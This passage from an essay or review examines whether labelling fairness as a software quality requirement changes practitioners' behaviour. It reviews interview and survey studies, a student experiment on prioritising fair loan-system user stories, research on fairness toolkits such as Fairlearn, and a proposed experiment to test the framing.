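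The obstacles have changed less. Practitioners complained of missing metrics, poor data and lack of time in 2019, and again in both later interview studies. They also still favour fixing fairness problems by changing their data. Among Holstein and colleagues' respondents whose teams had tried to fix such a problem, 73 percent had collected more training data. In the later interviews, people talked mostly about balancing and extending their datasets.

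### How practitioners rank fairness

Participants in the 2023 survey also compared fairness, within the fields they knew best, with six other qualities: accuracy, reliability, performance, usability, security and safety, and ease of maintenance. In most comparisons, the most common answer put fairness lower. In law, however, fairness came ahead of accuracy. In medicine, participants rated it well below most of the other qualities, although only 14 people answered for medicine and the sciences.

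Everyone in the survey had worked on at least one project that treated fairness as a non-functional requirement, yet most ranked it near the bottom. The label evidently does not guarantee a high rank. It may still have helped, because the same people might have ranked fairness even lower without it, or not thought of it at all. A low rank also does not mean that developers neglect fairness, since a developer who puts accuracy first may still test for both.

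Rankings can also depend on who does the ranking. For *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, 54 software engineering students worked in random pairs on the requirements for an imaginary AI system that assesses loans. Each pair rated the priority of 24 user stories from 1 ("do not implement") to 4. Eight stories promoted fairness, eight threatened it and eight were neutral. One story would add extra scrutiny of applicants from low-income neighbourhoods, and another would add a way to assess customers with little credit history.

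After the task, the students answered a confidential questionnaire about themselves. The researchers compared the 13 pairs in which at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+ with the other 14 pairs.

| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fair stories given top priority (out of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Unfair stories given lowest priority (out of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
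| Total choices in favour of fairness (out of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Fair stories rejected or unfair ones given top priority | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The title claims more than these results can support. The diverse pairs rejected more of the unfair stories, but they gave top priority to fewer of the fair ones, and their overall lead was less than half a story. The researchers ran no test of statistical significance because the sample was so small. If pairs' total scores had a standard deviation of two stories, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be

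2 × √(1/13 + 1/14) ≈ 0.77

Chance could then easily produce the observed difference of 0.42. The researchers also chose after the task to compare pairs by sexual orientation, because this split them into groups of similar size. Other differences between the students could have affected the results.

Combining the two groups shows a clearer pattern. On average, pairs rejected nearly five of the eight unfair stories but gave top priority to only about two of the eight fair ones. The students were much more willing to refuse a harmful feature than to insist on a helpful one. If working engineers behave the same way, a quality label might help more with fairness work that someone has to add to a project, such as collecting better data or writing tests. The experiment did not test this, because every pair received the same task, with fairness presented in the same way.

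### Toolkits and checklists

A fairness toolkit, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn or IBM's AI Fairness 360, is a package of ready-made code for measuring and reducing bias. Valença and de Souza Santos describe toolkits as a "plug-and-play" way to apply technical methods. Toolkits are a good test of both predictions because they turn fairness into a routine and also fix in advance what the routine will measure.

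In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) studied how toolkits affect their users. They asked 30 machine learning practitioners to develop a model and explain what they were doing. Eleven had already used Fairlearn and nine had used AI Fairness 360. The others did one task, received a tutorial on a toolkit and then did a second task. The researchers could therefore compare newcomers before and after the tutorial, and newcomers with experienced users.

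The toolkits made practitioners more aware of fairness metrics and more likely to use them, as supporters would expect. They did not affect how much people thought about wider harms, such as offensive categories in a dataset, poor conditions for the workers who label the data, and systems whose purpose is harmful. Some participants also treated the toolkit as a formality and did not consider what its metrics left out.

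The evidence for the critics is therefore mixed. Practitioners did not, on the whole, think less about wider harms after they learned to use a toolkit, but the toolkit did not help them with those concerns. A team that used one on the street cameras imagined earlier could compare error rates between groups, but the comparison would not prompt the team to ask whether the city should install the cameras.

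Balayn and colleagues also report earlier research in which practitioners often redefined their task inappropriately to suit the tools they had. This is a more direct kind of narrowing. If the bank's toolkit handled only yes-or-no decisions, for example, the team might test who gets a loan and ignore the interest rates that successful applicants pay.

The study has limits. The participants were volunteers, many of whom wanted to learn about algorithmic harms, and people who have just had a tutorial on fairness metrics are likely to mention them. An interview of an hour or two also can't show how people use a toolkit after a year, when they know it well and a deadline is close. Balayn and colleagues concluded that training, personal background and especially organisational incentives affected how people used the toolkits.

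In *From Expectation to Habit*, Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024) analysed 181 survey responses from software practitioners to see which attitudes went with using fairness toolkits. People's intention to use a toolkit depended mainly on whether they believed it would work and whether they were in the habit of using such tools. Habit also predicted actual use.

Voria and colleagues recommend making fairness part of the daily routine, and supporters might take this as evidence for doing so. But people who habitually use a tool can be expected to report using it. The survey relied on the same people's answers for both attitudes and use, so it cannot show that creating a habit would lead a reluctant team to adopt a toolkit. It also cannot show whether habitual users examine the results carefully, and critics would suspect that habit makes people less careful.

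Checklists have a similar weakness, because they contain only what their writers thought of. Some of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees were on teams that met to imagine everything that might go wrong with a product, and then tested for it. One noted that nobody on the team had expertise in every type of bias, particularly across different cultures. About half of the survey respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release, despite running user studies. A list could still help a team that would otherwise check nothing, especially if it drew on other teams' experience. Two-thirds of those who answered a question about tools for sharing such knowledge said the tools would be very or extremely useful.

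### The label, the law and the customer

The most direct remark about framing comes from a data science manager with nine years' experience, one of the 26 practitioners in the international study. The manager said fairness would lose out to other features unless someone had "explicitly framed" it "as a product requirement". Supporters could quote this as proof that framing matters.

However, a product requirement is more than a label, because a client or manager expects it to be met and can reject software that doesn't meet it. The bank's staff might all agree that fairness is a quality of good software, but no programmer would have to do anything until someone required a gap of no more than five percentage points. The manager's own practice supports this reading. The manager measured statistical parity and several other fairness conditions with Fairlearn, so knowing how to measure fairness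 was not enough to give it priority.

Calling something a quality can have little effect on its own. Maintainability has been on the international standard list of software qualities since 1991, yet teams still accumulate technical debt. Holstein and colleagues' interviewees took more initiative on security than on fairness, but a break-in costs the software's owner money, so the difference may not be due to security being labelled a quality.

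Customers can push engineers toward fairness or away from it. One participant in the international study said the team talked to the client when it needed more time but did not measure fairness, because its main concern was performance. If the client had asked for fairness, the team would have had a reason to measure it. The 2019 interviews and Amazon's reversal over same-day delivery suggest that bad publicity can also create pressure where there was none.

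The law can require a company to act on fairness whether or not its engineers call it a quality. Meta built its system for housing advertisements under a settlement with the US government. But the law can also make fairness harder to test. Holstein and colleagues report that privacy law and school policies typically prevent companies that serve American schoolchildren from collecting data on individual pupils' race or gender. Without that data, a team could not compare those groups of pupils, even if it considered fairness a quality.

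In practice these influences overlap. The students who ranked requirements for the loan system gave ethics, banking regulations and profit as reasons in the same exercise. If a company announces that fairness is a quality, hires a lawyer to prepare for new legislation and extends its deadlines, an improvement the following year could be due to any of the three.

### The comparison that would settle it

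None of these studies compares teams given fairness as a quality goal with teams given it as an ethical or legal duty. An experiment could do so by adapting the students' task for professional teams. Every team would receive the same loan system, deadline and written fairness criterion, such as an equal opportunity gap of no more than five percentage points. Only the heading above the criterion would differ, with each team randomly assigned "quality requirements", "legal obligations" or "ethical principles".

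The legal heading would need care, since engineers may assume that breaking the law brings a penalty. To separate the effect of the heading from the effect of an expected penalty, the researchers could tell half the teams under each heading that the client will reject a system that fails the condition, and tell the other half nothing about rejection. If the heading made a difference only among teams told about rejection, its effect would depend on the client's threat to reject the system.

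The system should also contain a flaw that the written condition does not cover, such as the low approval rate for black women in the earlier example of overlapping groups. Supporters would predict that teams with the quality heading write more tests and are more willing to miss the deadline when a test fails. Critics would predict that these teams are also less likely to find the hidden flaw.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the one with students unless the heading had a strong effect. Suppose the researchers again gave pairs of people user stories to rank, and scores had a standard deviation of two stories. They would need about 250 pairs under each heading to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a story, or 16 pairs under each for a difference of two stories.

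A large company could test whether calling fairness a quality changes what engineers do by adding it to the quality checklist of half its teams, chosen at random, and to the rest a year later. During that year, the law, the market and the company's general policies would be the same for both halves. An outside reviewer who did not know which teams had the new checklist could then examine both halves' products for bias, including kinds the checklist does not mention.
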